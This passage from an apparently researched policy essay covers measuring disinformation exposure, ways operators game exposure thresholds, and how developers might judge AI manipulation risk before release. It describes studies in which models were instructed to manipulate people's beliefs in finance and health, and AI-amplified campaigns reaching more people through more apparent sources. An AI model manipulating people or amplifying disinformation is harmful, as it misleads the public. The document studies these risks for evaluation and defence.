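The hardest technical step is recognising the same claim in different words, images and languages. Filters that hide posts a user has already seen can't do this, because they match posts rather than claims. Language models can compare meanings, but they will make mistakes that affect broad and narrow campaigns differently.

Suppose software recognises each paraphrase of a claim 70% of the time, independently of the others. If 9 million people each see one paraphrase, the software records a reach of 6.3 million. If 1 million people each see nine, it misses only about 20 people but records an average of 6.3 exposures per person instead of nine. Missed paraphrases therefore cause the software to underestimate reach in a broad campaign and frequency in a narrow one.

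False matches inflate the count of repeated exposures. If the software treats "the vaccine causes infertility" and "the vaccine causes heart disease" as the same claim, it counts someone who sees each once as having seen one claim twice. The truth-rating experiments don't show that the two claims would reinforce each other. Platforms should therefore publish how often their software misses matches or makes false ones, based on samples that people have checked.

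#### Gaming

If a metric has a cut-off, operators can stay below it. For example, if a platform investigates only when many people have seen a claim three or more times, an operator can aim for two exposures per person, which is also the most effective number in the example with 20% and 40% chances. Publishing the full distribution of exposures per person makes this tactic visible.

Operators can still use bots to change the distribution, as they have done with view counts. Platforms can also make frequency look low by defining claims very narrowly or using short periods. Independent auditors would need to check how claims and periods are defined, and regulators would need to keep those definitions the same from one report to the next. Otherwise an apparent fall in repetition might only reflect a change in counting.

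### Judging a model before release

Before releasing a model, an AI developer has no exposures to count, because nobody has used the model for a disinformation campaign.

Developers can measure part of the response curve. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the US and India. The researchers told models to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in areas such as finance and health, then measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether they succeeded. Success in one area didn't predict success in another, and the models were least effective on health. A developer therefore can't measure one response curve and use it for every subject.

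These studies tested conversations, but even a good test of a single message would miss the important risk that AI can spread a claim to more people, or through more apparent sources, without making it more persuasive. Suppose a human campaign shows a claim once to 100,000 people and persuades 5% of them, or 5,000. An AI model writes text that is no more persuasive, but it lets the operator show the claim to the same people from five apparent sources. If the first source has a 5% chance of persuading each person and each further source has a 10% chance, the campaign persuades about 37,700 people. If the model instead helps the operator reach 500,000 people once each, the campaign persuades 25,000. A persuasion test would show no difference between the human and AI texts in either case.

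A developer could estimate this added risk by comparing two totals:

Added effect = Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *N*<sub>AI</sub>(*n*) × *f*<sub>AI</sub>(*n*) − Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *N*<sub>0</sub>(*n*) × *f*<sub>0</sub>(*n*)

*N*<sub>AI</sub> and *f*<sub>AI</sub> describe a campaign that uses the model, and *N*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>0</sub> describe one without AI. Google already defines its manipulation level by the additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. The developer would have to guess the exposure counts from past campaigns, so it should publish a range of scenarios. After release, it could replace these guesses with counts from platforms, if the platforms agreed to share them. This supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring, but monitoring can't inform the decision to release the model.

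#### Simulated users

A developer might try to get around this problem by building an artificial social network, filling it with AI agents that simulate users, and seeing how they respond to repeated claims. This would cost little and wouldn't require deceiving real people.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether such agents respond to repetition as humans do. They told four small language models to act as social media users and showed them five feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. The models then rated this statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment.

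| Model | Change in truth rating after repetition | What happened to the other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | They rose, but by less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | They rose, and importance rose by more than truth |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | They fell |
| GPT-5-nano | No reliable change | Interest and sentiment fell slightly |

Only Gemma clearly showed the human pattern, in which repetition raises truth ratings in particular. Qwen's ratings rose more generally, which looks like a preference for anything familiar. Simulating 1 million users who each saw a claim five times would produce about 980,000 rating points with Gemma and about 100,000 with Llama. A developer using GPT-5-nano might conclude that repetition has no effect on belief.

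The other posts in the feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, compared with 6.4% for repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating combined. A simulation could therefore produce a different result if the developer changed the posts around the false claim.

Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Gemma matches human behaviour most closely of the four models, but they compared only two conditions, five repeats and none. Two conditions can't show whether Gemma's response curve has a threshold or flattens as the human curve does. They also tested only small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Until someone compares a model's whole curve with results from real people, developers can't use simulated users to decide whether reach or repetition is more dangerous.
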